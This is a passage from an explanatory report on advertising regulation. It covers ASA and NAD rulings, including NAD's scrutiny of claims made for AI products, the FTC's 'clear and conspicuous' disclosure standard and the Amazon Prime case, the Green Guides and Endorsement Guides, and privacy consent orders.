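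Rulings in an advertiser's favor are useful too. The ASA rejected complaints about a Shell advertisement that mentioned lower-carbon projects because the advertisement also made clear that Shell was still investing in oil and gas. The ASA now uses this case to show companies with high emissions that they can advertise their environmental work without misleading anyone.

CAP delivered 596,039 pieces of advice and training in 2025, mostly through online guidance. Its staff also answered 4,343 individual questions, many more than the number of formal rulings. An advertiser can therefore often get an opinion before running a campaign.

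CAP sometimes has to write guidance before there are any rulings to draw on. For new restrictions on advertising less healthy food, it had to consult again because lawyers found the legislation did not clearly exempt advertisements for a brand as a whole. The government amended the law and delayed its start until January 2026. CAP published its guidance a month before the law took effect.

### Claims about AI products

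Advertisers must have evidence for their claims, but this general requirement does not specify what evidence a claim about AI needs. NAD has begun to decide that case by case.

The lawyer Gonzalo Mon recounts in *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True* that Apple launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024 with the claim that its Apple Intelligence features were "available now", although several were not. In its 2025 decision, the National Advertising Division (NAD) warned advertisers not to imply that unreleased features are already available.

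Two months later, NAD ruled on the evidence for Microsoft's claim that its Copilot assistant made users more productive. Microsoft had a study in which users reported being more productive. NAD recommended changing the claim because it described an objective gain, while the study measured only how productive users felt.

At the end of 2025, NAD considered a baby monitor from Horizon Brands that was supposed to recognize an infant's emotions and alert parents to movement, "ensuring their safety". According to Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims*, NAD recommended that the company clearly disclose the limits of the emotion feature and drop both the promise of safety and the suggestion that parents could "rest easy". The company had submitted test results, but NAD had doubts about the tests and apparently had not seen how the company conducted them.

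NAD examined statistics more closely in its August 2026 decision on SafelyYou, which sells a camera system that detects falls in care homes. The company submitted data on more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities. NAD accepted its claims that staff receive an alert within seconds and that each sensor gives only one false alarm every two years, but rejected "proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs while elevating care". As Kilpatrick Townsend's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* explains, the studies showed only that communities using the system had better results, and the company stated in its own report that the studies did not establish a cause.

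Lawyers have summarized the decision as a warning that correlation is not causation, but this does not explain why NAD, according to BBB National Programs, accepted the claim that the system is "proven to reduce falls by 40%". Kilpatrick Townsend attributes the acceptance to the qualification "in the senior living communities we serve". That phrase specifies where falls became less frequent, but it does not show that the system was the reason. NAD may have read the narrower claim as a report of customers' results. Another company could copy the accepted wording, but it would have more trouble identifying the principle behind it.

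Some cases do not clarify the standard. Kami Vision advertised a fall detector with "99% accuracy, meaning no more false alerts". The company withdrew the claims after NAD began its inquiry, so the decision contains no analysis of them, as Kelley Drye's *NAD Continues to Scrutinize AI Claims* points out. NAD will hold the company to the withdrawal as if NAD had recommended it, but other makers of fall detectors learn only that NAD was interested in such claims.

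The ASA has addressed AI in advertising through monitoring and advice as well as rulings. For its *AI as a Marketing Term Report*, the ASA collected about 16,000 paid advertisements that used AI as a selling point, and it linked common claims to existing guidance. Its code covers only advertising, and *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* says that making laws for AI assistants themselves is not the ASA's job.

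### Case numbers and automated monitoring

BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the following results for cases that NAD closed in 2025. "Other" covers compliance checks, referrals to the government, and cases closed without a decision on the merits.

| Who started the case | All claims supported | Some claims supported | Claims modified or discontinued | Other | Total |
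|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor | 5 | 19 | 41 | 41 | 106 |
| NAD's own monitoring | 0 | 7 | 17 | 10 | 34 |
| Public interest group | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Consumer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 28 | 58 | 51 | 143 |

The ASA works on a much larger scale. In 2025 it resolved more than 40,000 complaints about 25,397 advertisements, and advertisers amended or removed 22,383 advertisements as a result. Very few of these cases ended in a published ruling. The total was about 300, judging from The Media Leader's *ASA’s AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year*, which attributes 68 formal rulings, or 23 percent of those published, to the ASA's automated monitoring.

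The monitoring system collected nearly 60 million online advertisements in 2025. An AI model flags those that may break the code, human experts review them, and the ASA feeds their conclusions back into the system. In 2012 the ASA spent 5 percent of its regulatory resources on proactive work of this kind and 67 percent on complaints. By the end of 2025 it spent 45 percent on proactive work and 38 percent on complaints.

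Monitoring also lets the ASA check whether advertisers who were never part of a case follow the rules. In one trial, it used large language models to assess nearly 6,000 alcohol-related advertisements against all its alcohol rules, and 96 percent appeared to comply. However, 48 percent of the advertisements for alcohol-free products raised possible problems, often because they did not state the alcohol content clearly.

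Social media influencers did much worse. In the ASA's 2025 study, only 57 percent of their advertisements were properly labeled, and 34 percent had no label. The ASA's 2021 study found 35 percent compliance, but it covered only Instagram, while the 2025 study added TikTok, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Many influencers were still ignoring a fairly simple rule years after the ASA had explained it.

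### Criticisms and replies

Both bodies depend on money from the industry they judge. All the challenged claims survived in only 6 of the 92 NAD cases in the first three columns of the table. That low rate is weak evidence of NAD's independence, because a company that pays up to $48,000 to file a challenge will usually pick a claim it expects to defeat. Three of the six successful defenses were by Procter & Gamble, for Crest products that a smaller company, GuruNanda, had challenged. Procter & Gamble may simply have had better evidence, but a large company can also afford more tests.

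The ASA's immediate concern is whether its funding will continue. Its chief executive, Guy Parker, wrote that the industry, including the online platforms, still had to solve a "funding challenge" in 2026.

Participation in NAD cases is voluntary, and 12 of the 143 cases ended with a referral to the government. One was AT&T's challenge to T-Mobile, a regular participant. BBB National Programs says that firms that refuse to comply often end up changing their advertising anyway. This is plausible as long as firms expect the FTC to act, so NAD's influence depends partly on the FTC's resources and priorities.

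Who brings the cases affects which questions get answered. Competitors started about three quarters of NAD's cases in 2025. AT&T, T-Mobile or Verizon was a party in 19 of the 22 telecommunications decisions that NAD listed, including follow-up checks on compliance, so claims about phone plans get frequent attention. Armstrong sees an advantage in this, because companies are unlikely to challenge claims that don't matter to buyers. But they have little reason to challenge an exaggeration that they use themselves. A case like *Winsted Hosiery*, where the whole industry used the same false label, might never arise in a system that relied only on competitors.

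NAD's own monitoring fills part of this gap. NAD looks for advertising that targets vulnerable people, raises new issues or makes claims that consumers cannot check. It opened all five of the AI cases described above on its own initiative. In one of them, SafelyYou, it examined the company's statistics without a competitor to point out their weaknesses.

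## 1970 to 2026: What "clear and conspicuous" came to require

NAD let the baby monitor company keep its claim about the emotion feature if it clearly disclosed the limits, and the FTC's window orders gave sellers a similar option. American law usually requires such a disclosure to be "clear and conspicuous", which is another open standard. Advertisers have a reason to test it, because a disclosure that people notice can weaken the claim it qualifies. For example, a seller who must disclose a monthly fee may prefer to put it in gray type at the bottom of the page.

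### From television to small screens

In October 1970, the FTC issued a policy statement on disclosures in television advertising. *.com Disclosures* (2013), an FTC staff guide to online advertising, cites the statement's position that an advertiser should not air a claim if viewers could not understand the disclosure it required. An advertiser therefore could not excuse an unreadable disclosure by pointing out that the commercial was short.

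A legal text from LawCatalog, citing research on television disclosures, reports that many disclaimers over the years did not meet the "clear and conspicuous" standard. In 2000 the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission issued a joint statement on telephone advertising that named four principles: prominence, closeness to the claim, absence of distractions, and clear wording. Around that time, the FTC brought more than a dozen cases in a single year over "mouseprint" (fine-print) disclosures.

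FTC staff published the first "Dot Com Disclosures" guide in May 2000 and revised it in 2013 for smartphones and social media. The main changes concerned where a disclosure appears. The 2000 guide asked for disclosures "near, and when possible, on the same screen" as the claim, according to Mondaq's *FTC Updates Social Media, Online Advertising Guidelines*. The 2013 guide asks for them "as close as possible". In one of its mock advertisements, a seller of home security cameras puts the price in the center column of a web page and the monthly fee in the left column. Someone on a phone has to zoom in on the center column to read it, and may never see the fee.

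The guide also limits what sellers can put behind a hyperlink. A link may lead to complicated details, such as a table of service plans, if its label describes them. It should not lead to basic cost information or serious safety warnings. Another mock advertisement is for a portable cooler that may let food spoil in a hot car. Under the guide, even a link labeled "Important Health Information" is not enough, because the warning belongs next to the claim.

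According to the guide, a disclosure is more likely to work if it is at least as large as the claim and contrasts with the background. Sellers may have to repeat it because people enter a website on different pages. If a short social media post has no room for a necessary disclosure, the seller should change the claim or advertise elsewhere, as in the 1970 statement.

Type size and position matter, but getting them right is not a safe harbor, because under the FTC guide a disclosure works only if consumers take in the information. Staff therefore suggested that sellers monitor how often people click on a link to a disclosure, and disclose the information another way if people don't click.

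Some firms nevertheless cited the guide to justify burying disclosures behind hyperlinks, a practice the FTC complained about when it opened a review in June 2022. An FTC lawyer promised a "start to finish reboot", and Faegre Drinker's *Reiterating Focus on Dark Patterns, the FTC's .com Disclosures Guidance* expected the new version in 2023. It has apparently not appeared, so sellers still have a guide that the FTC considers outdated. Digital Policy Alert's *Revision of FTC Dot Com Disclosure Guidelines concerning online advertising practices* lists nothing after the close of public comments in August 2022.

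### The definition in FTC orders

The FTC has been more exact in its orders against individual firms. Its usual definition of "clear and conspicuous" requires a disclosure to be "difficult to miss" and easily understandable by ordinary consumers. It then lists what that involves, and most of the listed requirements address practices that the 2013 guide warned against.

| Requirement | What the firm must do | Practice it prevents |
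|---|---|---|
| Difficult to miss | Make written text stand out by its size, contrast, position and time on screen, and make speech loud and slow enough to follow | Fine print, pale type, text that flashes past, hurried speech |
| Same medium as the claim | Speak the disclosure in an audio advertisement, write it in a printed one, and do both at once in a video with sound | A voice that makes the claim while small text carries the limits |
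| Unavoidable online | Put the disclosure where nobody can complete the transaction without encountering it | Terms behind a link, far down the page or in a pop-up that software blocks |
| Understandable | Use ordinary words, in every language in which the claim appears | Legal jargon, or a Spanish advertisement with English terms |
| Not contradicted | Remove anything in the advertisement that conflicts with the disclosure or weakens it | "No commitments" beside a subscription that renews automatically |

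The definition is stricter than the guide in some respects. The guide tells sellers to consider whether a disclosure is unavoidable, while a firm under one of these orders must make it unavoidable or risk civil penalties.

The last requirement also reflects a limit on disclosures, which can qualify a claim that would otherwise mislead but cannot correct a false one. A seller whose "free" product costs $12 has to remove the word "free", no matter how large it prints the price.

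### Whether people notice

In 2014 the FTC sent warning letters to more than 60 companies about inadequate disclosures, as Mouse Print's *FTC Warns Sellers to Make Disclosures “Clear and Conspicuous”* (2014) reports. By then FTC staff had begun testing whether better-designed disclosures help.

The test, which the agency published in December 2017, covered search advertisements and "native" advertisements, which resemble the articles around them. Researchers showed 24 people web pages roughly as they had originally appeared and showed 24 others the same pages with more prominent labels, according to MediaPost's *FTC: 'Common Sense' Techniques Improve Ad Disclosures*. The pages, some viewed on computers and some on phones, came from Google, Bing, Yahoo, Time, the Chicago Tribune and the men's magazine Gear Patrol. The researchers also tracked participants' eye movements.

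Few people noticed Google's original label in the upper right corner, so the researchers made the word "Ad" stand out more. On Time's mobile page, they replaced a small "sponsored content" label with a centered "paid content" and added "Ad" below the advertisement, as Mouse Print shows.

People recognized more of the advertisements on the modified pages. The combined effect of the changes was substantial and statistically significant, according to Covington's *FTC Studies Effectiveness of Disclosures in Contexts of Search Engines* (2018).

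At most 24 people in the study saw each version of a page, so one person's answer could move that page's result by four percentage points or more. Covington adds that the researchers relied on their own judgment of whether someone had recognized an advertisement, and did not test each design change separately. Designers therefore can't learn from the study whether to focus on color, position or wording. The study also tested whether people recognized advertising, which is easier than understanding when a free trial ends and what the service will then cost.

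The modified pages used techniques the FTC already recommended, so the results support its design advice. But a seller could follow that advice and still leave some customers uninformed, because better recognition does not mean that everyone recognized the advertisements.

According to the FTC's complaint, Amazon changed its American sign-up page for Prime, its paid membership program, in 2020. It replaced the link for declining with a "No thanks" button, moved the price out of the terms and conditions, and mentioned Prime or the free trial on the enrollment button. Sign-ups fell, and two executives reversed the changes. The drop suggests but does not prove that the old page had enrolled people who did not want Prime, since the old design may also have persuaded more people who understood the offer.

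### Amazon Prime

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 under Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which covers online subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels. ROSCA requires a seller to disclose all material terms "clearly and conspicuously" before obtaining billing information, to get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and to provide a simple way to cancel. A breach of ROSCA counts as a breach of an FTC rule, so the FTC could seek civil penalties.

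The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2024) describes the page at the center of the case, which customers saw while checking out with another product. An orange button offered "FREE Two-Day Shipping", and clicking it immediately enrolled the customer in Prime, even if the customer never finished the purchase. To decline, the customer had to click a blue link, which in one version read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The monthly price and the automatic renewal were in small print below.

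Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case, comparing the font and placement of its terms with disclosures that other courts had accepted under a California law on renewals. Judge John Chun instead considered the whole screen and when it appeared. Ballard Spahr (2024) reports that he noted the small print, the contrast between the prominent button and the inconspicuous link, and the interruption of the customer's shopping. He concluded that a reasonable customer trying to complete a purchase could miss the terms. At that stage he had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true.

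The evidence on whether Amazon customers knew they were signing up later proved mixed. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) quotes the statement "customers sign up without knowing they did" from an internal Amazon document. But several employees testified that this happened to only a small number of people.

Chun decided one disclosure issue without a trial. Amazon had collected billing information before showing Prime's terms, and he wrote that "no reasonable jury" could find otherwise (Morton, 2025, *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit*). A court can check the order of two screens from screenshots.

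It was harder to establish whether the terms were clear and conspicuous, and the judge left that question to a jury. According to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), he pointed to wording in the sign-up process that called the service "FREE" and promised "no commitments", which could have violated the requirement. He also left open whether customers had given informed consent, but rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague to enforce.

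The jury never answered these questions, because the parties settled in September 2025, on the fourth day of the trial. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrollment or obstacles to canceling had affected 35 million consumers. The settlement treated low use of Prime as a rough sign that a customer had not meant to join. Customers qualified for automatic refunds if they had enrolled through one of the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period.

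The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) does not use the FTC's itemized definition. It defines "clear and conspicuous" in a single sentence, as "easily noticeable and easily understandable by reasonable consumers". It then gives Amazon five specific instructions:

- provide a clear way to decline, without wording such as "no thanks, I don't want free shipping";
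- mention Prime membership in the invitation to join;
- remove the "double-stacked" sign-up button;
- use "renews" or a similar word on every sign-up page; and
- always show the price and the renewal feature on the sign-up page.

These instructions apply in addition to the general duty, so Amazon cannot satisfy the order just by following them. They also fit Amazon's pages closely, so a company with a different design would learn less from them. If the FTC adopts a new subscription rule, the rule's requirements will replace these parts of the order.

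The 2013 guide had already described the main problem, that customers buying one product may miss even a fairly prominent disclosure about a trial subscription to another. It suggested making them choose between answers, with none preselected, before they put the first product in the cart.

### A sign-up screen before and after

Suppose an online grocery store offers a membership called Plus, which is free for 30 days and then costs $12 a month. A customer buying coffee sees the offer during checkout. The table shows whether two versions of the checkout screen meet the itemized definition.

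| Requirement | First version: fails | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult to miss | Pale, small type below the sign-up button mentions a renewal | "Free for 30 days, then $12 a month" appears above the button in dark type, as large as the headline |
| Same medium as the claim | A voice in a short video promises free delivery, and nobody mentions the price | The voice and the text on screen both state the price and the renewal |
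| Unavoidable online | The price is behind a link labeled "Terms" | The price and renewal are on the same screen as both buttons, including on phones |
| Understandable | "Enrollment authorizes recurring remittance at the prevailing rate" | "Renews every month until you cancel" |
| Not contradicted | The headline promises "No commitments", and the button reads "Get free delivery" | The headline is gone, and two equally visible buttons read "Start Plus trial" and "No thanks" |

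ROSCA also requires the store to show the repaired screen before it asks for the customer's card details. After Chun's ruling, charging a card the customer saved during an earlier purchase would be risky.

### What remains a matter of judgment

The repaired screen is much better, but the definition does not specify how many people must understand the screen. Suppose the store questions 1,000 people who joined through it and finds that 80 did not realize they would have to pay after the trial. Under the 2013 guide, a disclosure should be improved if "a significant proportion of reasonable consumers" miss it, but the guide gives no number. Eight percent is close to the nine percent that was enough in the 1952 arthritis case, and well above the 1.4 percent that the FTC disregarded in the Firestone case. The store could reasonably argue that some of the 80 had not paid attention, and the FTC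 could answer that busy shoppers often fail to pay attention.

Someone also has to decide when an accurate word becomes a contradiction. "Free for 30 days" is true and useful to customers. But if the store repeats "free" four times and prints the price once, readers may think Plus costs nothing, even though each statement is accurate.

Another difficulty is that the offer interrupts the purchase. A customer who came to buy coffee may still press whichever button seems to lead to the checkout. Moving the offer to a separate page after the purchase would reduce that risk, but probably also the number of people who join deliberately. The itemized definition does not require the store to move it, although Chun treated the timing of Amazon's offer as relevant to whether its terms were clear and conspicuous.

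## 1980 to 2026: FTC industry guides and their revision

FTC staff wrote the guide to online disclosures. Industry guides have more authority because the commissioners adopt them and the government prints them in the Code of Federal Regulations alongside binding rules, but they are still only the FTC's interpretation of Section 5.

The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), usually called the Green Guides, cover words such as "recyclable", "biodegradable" and "eco-friendly". They do not bind companies or the FTC, and a company may satisfy Section 5 without following them. If a label conflicts with them, the FTC must still prove the label is deceptive.

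The FTC had to meet this burden in its case against ECM BioFilms, which sold an additive that supposedly made plastic biodegradable. Under the guides, an unqualified "degradable" claim is deceptive for trash that does not decompose completely within a year. In 2015 an administrative law judge found that the FTC's lawyers had not proved that consumers understood the claim that way. The commissioners reviewed the same consumer surveys and ruled against the company, but only because a significant minority of consumers expected the plastic to break down within five years.

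Much of the practical help in the guides comes from short examples, which give a claim, the facts behind it and the FTC's view of it. In one, a rug maker raises the recycled fiber in its rugs from 2 to 3 percent and advertises "50% more recycled content than before". The arithmetic is correct, but the claim is likely to suggest a large improvement. Another example shows a laser printer in a bird's nest, with the words "Buy our printer. Make a change." The FTC considers this an environmental claim even though the text never mentions the environment. Many examples also include acceptable wording.

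### How the FTC revised the Green Guides

The FTC doesn't have to consult anyone before it changes a guide. According to the FTC's operating manual, the federal law on public notice and comment does not apply to interpretations of this kind, and FTC procedure lets the agency decide whether to conduct studies or hold hearings. The FTC still consulted widely on the Green Guides, which it had issued in 1992 and revised in 1996 and 1998.

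The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2010), a proposed revision of the guides, describes how the agency reviewed them. The FTC started its ten-year review in November 2007, a year early, because green advertising was growing fast. It asked whether companies still needed the guides and which new claims to cover, and received 75 comments. It then held three workshops, one each on carbon offsets, packaging, and buildings and textiles. More than 450 people took part, and the FTC received another 125 comments.

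Several people doubted that companies were following the guides, though nobody suggested abolishing them. TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, had reviewed over 1,000 products and complained that many carried vague claims such as "green" with no definition or evidence. A packaging consultancy estimated that 20 percent of the exhibitors at a trade show made misleading claims. Others reported that important companies in the printing industry had never heard of the guides. The FTC promised to publicize the guides more and proposed to state more clearly that they also cover sales between businesses.

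The FTC had also asked for evidence of how consumers understand environmental claims, but received very little. Most of the surveys submitted were about attitudes. One, for example, found that 90 percent of consumers consider the environment when they buy things, but did not show what they think "eco-friendly" means. The agency therefore paid for its own study in the summer of 2009. It published its proposal in October 2010, took more comments, and adopted the final text in October 2012, almost five years after the first notice. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Issues Long-Awaited Revised "Green Guides"* (2012) pointed out that the previous revision was fourteen years old.

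### What people think "green" means

The research company Harris Interactive questioned 3,777 members of its internet panel to test 16 claims on three products (wrapping paper, a laundry basket and kitchen flooring). Each person answered questions about two of the 48 combinations, chosen at random, so about 157 people considered each one. Some claims were general ("green"), some were specific ("made with recycled materials"), and some combined the two. The study also included a non-environmental claim, "new and improved". Responses to this claim showed how many people would credit a product with environmental benefits whatever the label said.

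People tended to read "green" and "eco-friendly" as promises of specific and far-reaching benefits, which very few products have. The results also indicated that sellers could narrow this impression by naming a particular benefit. Answers were similar for all three products, and whether or not people cared about the environment. The FTC took this as support for giving general advice instead of separate advice for each type of product.

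The panel was not a random sample of Americans, and participants never saw an advertisement. They were only asked to suppose they saw wrapping paper "advertised or labeled as" green. The FTC warned that this method might not be suitable for testing a particular advertisement. It also had not tested whether extra information would clear up the confusion it found about "made with renewable materials", so it had to ask the public.

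### "Green" and "recyclable" across the versions

The 2012 text is more exact than the earlier ones on several common claims.

| Unqualified claim | Versions before 2012 | 2012 version |
|---|---|---|
| "Green", "eco-friendly" | Likely to suggest broad benefits, so sellers should prove every meaning, qualify the claim or avoid it | Sellers should not make the claim without qualifying it |
| "Recyclable" | Acceptable if a "substantial majority" of consumers or communities have recycling facilities for the item | The same test, with "substantial majority" defined as at least 60 percent |
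| "Degradable" | The item must break down completely within a "reasonably short period" | For solid waste, the period is one year, which rules out items that usually go to landfills, incinerators or recycling plants |
| "Compostable" | The item must turn into usable compost in a "timely manner" | This means about as fast as the other materials in the compost |

The earlier versions let a seller call a product "green" if it could prove everything the word suggested. The FTC removed that option, which the study indicated almost no seller could meet. A seller can still write "Eco-friendly: made with recycled materials" if it prints the second part clearly and can prove it. But the recycled material must also make the product better for the environment overall, so the seller may have to check whether using it caused some other harm.

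FTC staff had already used the 60 percent figure for "recyclable" informally. Access is measured where the product is sold, so a container sold only in Missouri can be labeled "recyclable" if at least 60 percent of people in Missouri can recycle it, even if most Americans cannot. Below 60 percent, the seller has to add a warning, which should be stronger when fewer people have access. If access falls slightly short, "This product may not be recyclable in your area" is enough. If only a few towns accept the item, the label should say so. "Recyclable where facilities exist" is not enough in either case, because readers cannot tell from it that facilities are scarce.

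This threshold is fairly generous to sellers. Up to 40 percent of the people who see an unqualified label may have nowhere to recycle the item, while some older advertisements were deceptive because they misled a much smaller share of people. The two shares aren't directly comparable, since people without access may know what their town collects and so not be misled. Still, a seller can check access to recycling much more easily than it can survey its customers.

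Some of the new detail came from individual cases. In 2009 the FTC charged Kmart and two other companies with falsely calling products biodegradable when the products usually ended up where they could not decompose quickly. The 2012 version applies the same reasoning to all sellers. It also defines scientific evidence more fully, requiring each study to be considered alongside all the other relevant research. The FTC had used this wording in a 2010 settlement with the Indoor Tanning Association.

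### The 2012 text in 2026

In December 2022 the FTC voted 4-0 to begin the next review. It asked, among other things, whether to change the 60 percent threshold and what to do about items that recycling programs collect but never recycle. The agency extended the comment deadline from February to April 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *Green Guides Update* (2023).

The FTC has not proposed a new text since. In March 2025, Mon and Rogers reported in *What's Next for the Green Guides* that Commissioner Melissa Holyoak supported an update, provided that nobody treated the guides as law or as a substitute for what consumers understand. Mon and Rogers did not expect an update soon. In October 2025, Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the agency was still working on the guides, according to GALA's *FTC Bureau of Consumer Protection Director on Privacy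 Rules and AI Regulation*. In February 2026, the advertising lawyer Greenbaum described the review as "currently stalled" in *It Isn't Easy Being Green*. The 2012 version was still in force in July 2026.

The FTC's Green Guides give companies no specific guidance on some of the most common environmental claims. The FTC left out "sustainable", "natural" and "organic" in 2012, either because it did not know enough to give useful advice or because it wanted to avoid contradicting other agencies, as CleanLink's *Federal Trade Commission Issues Revised "Green Guides"* explains. On carbon offsets, the guides tell sellers not to sell the same reduction twice, not to count reductions that the law already requires, and to disclose if a reduction will not happen for at least two years. They do not define "carbon neutral". A coalition that includes the packaging trade group FPA has urged the FTC to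 finish updating the guides and has listed claims that companies need help with, including "low-emission", "responsibly manufactured" and battery sustainability.

The guides depend on what consumers think words mean, but the FTC's main study of that question dates from 2009. People may understand "green" differently after years of seeing it on packages. Meanwhile, the European Union has restricted generic environmental claims through binding law.

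### "Results not typical"

The Endorsement Guides cover testimonials, reviews and other praise that consumers take to be someone's own opinion. The FTC completed the first version in 1980. Under that version, an advertisement in which a customer described her results was likely to suggest that other buyers would get similar ones. A seller who could not prove this could disclose either the results that buyers generally got or that the customer's experience might not apply to other people.

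The second option was much easier. A diet company could show a woman who had lost 50 pounds, print "Results not typical" beneath her picture, and never mention that most customers lost far less. The FTC later called this a safe harbor, because an advertiser that included the disclaimer could expect the agency not to challenge the ad.

The FTC then commissioned two studies of whether such disclaimers worked. The marketing researchers Manoj Hastak and Michael Mazis showed people advertisements with testimonials for dietary supplements, weight-loss products and business opportunities. Some carried a prominent "Results not typical" disclaimer. Others had a much blunter warning that the testimonials came from a few people and that readers were unlikely to have similar results. The FTC concluded that neither disclaimer did enough to stop readers from believing the testimonials were representative.

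Larger type would not have solved this problem, since the disclaimers in the studies were already easy to see. One likely explanation is that they didn't tell readers what result was typical. Someone who reads that a customer lost 50 pounds and that this is "not typical" may still guess that a typical customer loses 40.

In 2009 the FTC removed the safe harbor. A seller who cannot show that a testimonial is representative should now disclose what buyers can generally expect. The revised guides give the example of a heat pump advertisement in which three homeowners report that their monthly bills fell by $100, $125 and $150. Adding "Results not typical" does not stop the advertisement from being deceptive, but adding "the average homeowner saves $35 per month" may, if the seller has evidence for that figure.

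The FTC acknowledged that a strong disclaimer might work in some advertisements, and that the FTC would have the burden of proving otherwise. A seller with reliable tests of its own advertisement could still use one. But most sellers now have to find out what their typical customer achieves, or stop using their most impressive testimonials. Sellers had been able to use the FTC's approved wording for 29 years, and buyers had no way of knowing that it did not work.

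### Influencers and fake reviews

The Endorsement Guides also cover payments to endorsers. By the time of its 1984 *Cliffdale* order on the gas-saving valve, the FTC already expected advertisers to disclose connections to endorsers that readers would not anticipate. The 2009 version applied this principle to bloggers. In one example, a student who blogs about video games reviews a game system that its manufacturer gave him for free. He should tell his readers about the gift because they would probably want to know.

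The FTC revised the guides again in 2023, by which time influencers were a normal part of advertising. Simply tagging a brand in a social media post can now count as an endorsement, and a computer-generated influencer can count as an endorser. The FTC also warned that a platform's built-in label for paid posts may not be noticeable enough. It added a definition of "clear and conspicuous" that resembles the one in its orders, under which a disclosure on social media should be unavoidable. In a separate section, it warned that a disclosure that works for adults may not work for children.

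The 2023 version also covers attempts to distort customer reviews. Sellers should not buy fake praise, post fake complaints about a competitor or hide bad reviews. A seller might also ask customers privately what they thought, then invite only the happy ones to post a review. The FTC considers that this can be deceptive or unfair if it makes the reviews as a whole substantially more positive, even if every review is honest. Because a guide carries no penalties, the FTC followed it with a binding rule on reviews and testimonials in 2024.

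### When states and private plaintiffs use the guides

A guide can have more legal force in state court than at the FTC. California prohibits misleading environmental claims, but a company has a defense if its claim conforms to the Green Guides. The guides are a safe harbor in those cases, although the FTC never agreed to be bound by them. Maine and Minnesota have also written the guides into their statutes.

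Other state laws are stricter than the guides. Greenbaum mentions Colorado's requirements for proving that a product is compostable and California's requirements for calling a product recyclable. The California law, from 2021, borrows the 60 percent figure and applies it twice. Recycling programs covering at least 60 percent of the state's population must collect the material, and the facilities that serve at least 60 percent of those programs must sort it for recycling. This partly answers the question the FTC raised in 2022 about items that people put in the recycling bin but nobody recycles. A company that sells nationwide may have to follow the California standard everywhere or print separate packaging.

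Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, but consumers can sue under state deception laws and cite the guides as evidence of what a reasonable person would understand. PolitiFact's *Red light on greenwashing* reports that consumers did so in a 2023 lawsuit against Nike over its environmental claims. A company that departs from the guides therefore risks lawsuits even when the FTC does not pursue the case.

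This makes the guides less voluntary in practice. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has recognized that companies sometimes feel they must comply with a non-binding policy statement even if they disagree with it. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, cited this as a reason for agencies to take public comments before issuing such statements. The argument applies at least as strongly to guides that state legislatures have adopted. State adoption also means that delay at the FTC affects state law, so a company defending itself in California still has to rely on examples from 2012.

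### Asking the FTC directly

A company can ask the FTC a question that the published material does not answer. FTC staff have issued advisory opinions for decades, and the agency's website lists 384 of them. In one, staff attorney Joshua S. Millard answered a question about marking the word "copy" on items covered by the Hobby Protection Act, a law on imitation coins and other collectibles. Under FTC procedure, staff will not answer hypothetical questions. They also ordinarily refuse if the agency is already investigating the same conduct, or if an informed answer would require extensive research or testing.

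The consumer protection bureau announced another program in September 2026, according to CFO Dive. Businesses and other interested groups can use an online form to report "genuine ambiguities" and "substantive conflicts" in the FTC's rules. If the bureau decides that a problem deserves an answer, it may issue and publish guidance so that other companies can benefit. Mufarrige said the program was meant to make the agency's requirements easier to understand.

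The bureau will reject requests to restate a rule, questions that its plain-language guidance already answers, and attempts by a business to reduce its own legal responsibilities. A company therefore cannot use the program to get approval for an advertisement and then blame the FTC if the advertisement turns out to be misleading.

The program may be most useful for technical questions, such as which of two conflicting requirements applies to a particular label. It is less likely to settle what "sustainable" means. The announcement refers to rules, and it is unclear whether the bureau will accept questions about guides. Even if it does, its lawyers could not learn what consumers understand by "sustainable" from the FTC's own texts alone. They would need research like the 2009 study.

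## 1990s to 2026: Negotiated consent orders used as precedent

The FTC writes each guide for a whole industry, while a consent order binds only the company that signs it. Lawyers for other companies still study these orders closely to learn what the FTC objects to. They rely on the orders most in privacy and data security, where the FTC has brought cases since the late 1990s and settled nearly all of them. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, by the law professors Solove and Hartzog, reports that the FTC had issued more than 170 privacy complaints by early 2014 and that only one had produced a judicial opinion.

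### What a company signs

The FTC starts a case by investigating a company, usually confidentially. If the staff decide that the company has broken the law, they draft a complaint describing the violation and an order describing the remedy. The company can contest the charges before an administrative law judge or a federal court. If it signs the order instead, it gives up its right to appeal but does not admit to breaking the law.

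The commissioners then vote on the settlement. They need to find only that a case would serve the public interest and that they have "reason to believe" the company violated Section 5, not that it actually did. *Indictments Do Not a Common Law Make* (Szoka, 2014) quotes former commissioner Thomas Rosch, who called this "a low threshold".

If the commissioners approve, the FTC publishes the complaint and the proposed order with a more readable analysis of both. Anyone can comment, normally for 30 days, before the commissioners decide whether to make the order final. They answer comments by letter, and commissioners who disagree with a case sometimes publish a dissent.

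In December 1995 the FTC adopted 20 years as the standard life of its administrative orders, though some duties end sooner. Of the 154 privacy settlements that Solove and Hartzog examined, 86 included at least one duty lasting 20 years. The duties often go well beyond a promise to stop the challenged conduct.

| Duty | Example |
|---|---|
| Change the practice | FrostWire, a file-sharing company, could no longer make downloaded files public by default without telling users clearly |
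| Repair the damage | Sony BMG had to offer customers a free program to remove copy-protection software it had installed on their computers |
| Delete data | Aspen Way, a rent-to-own company, had to destroy data it had gathered by monitoring and tracking customers |
| Set up a program | Google had to put someone in charge of privacy, train employees and assess the risks of new products |
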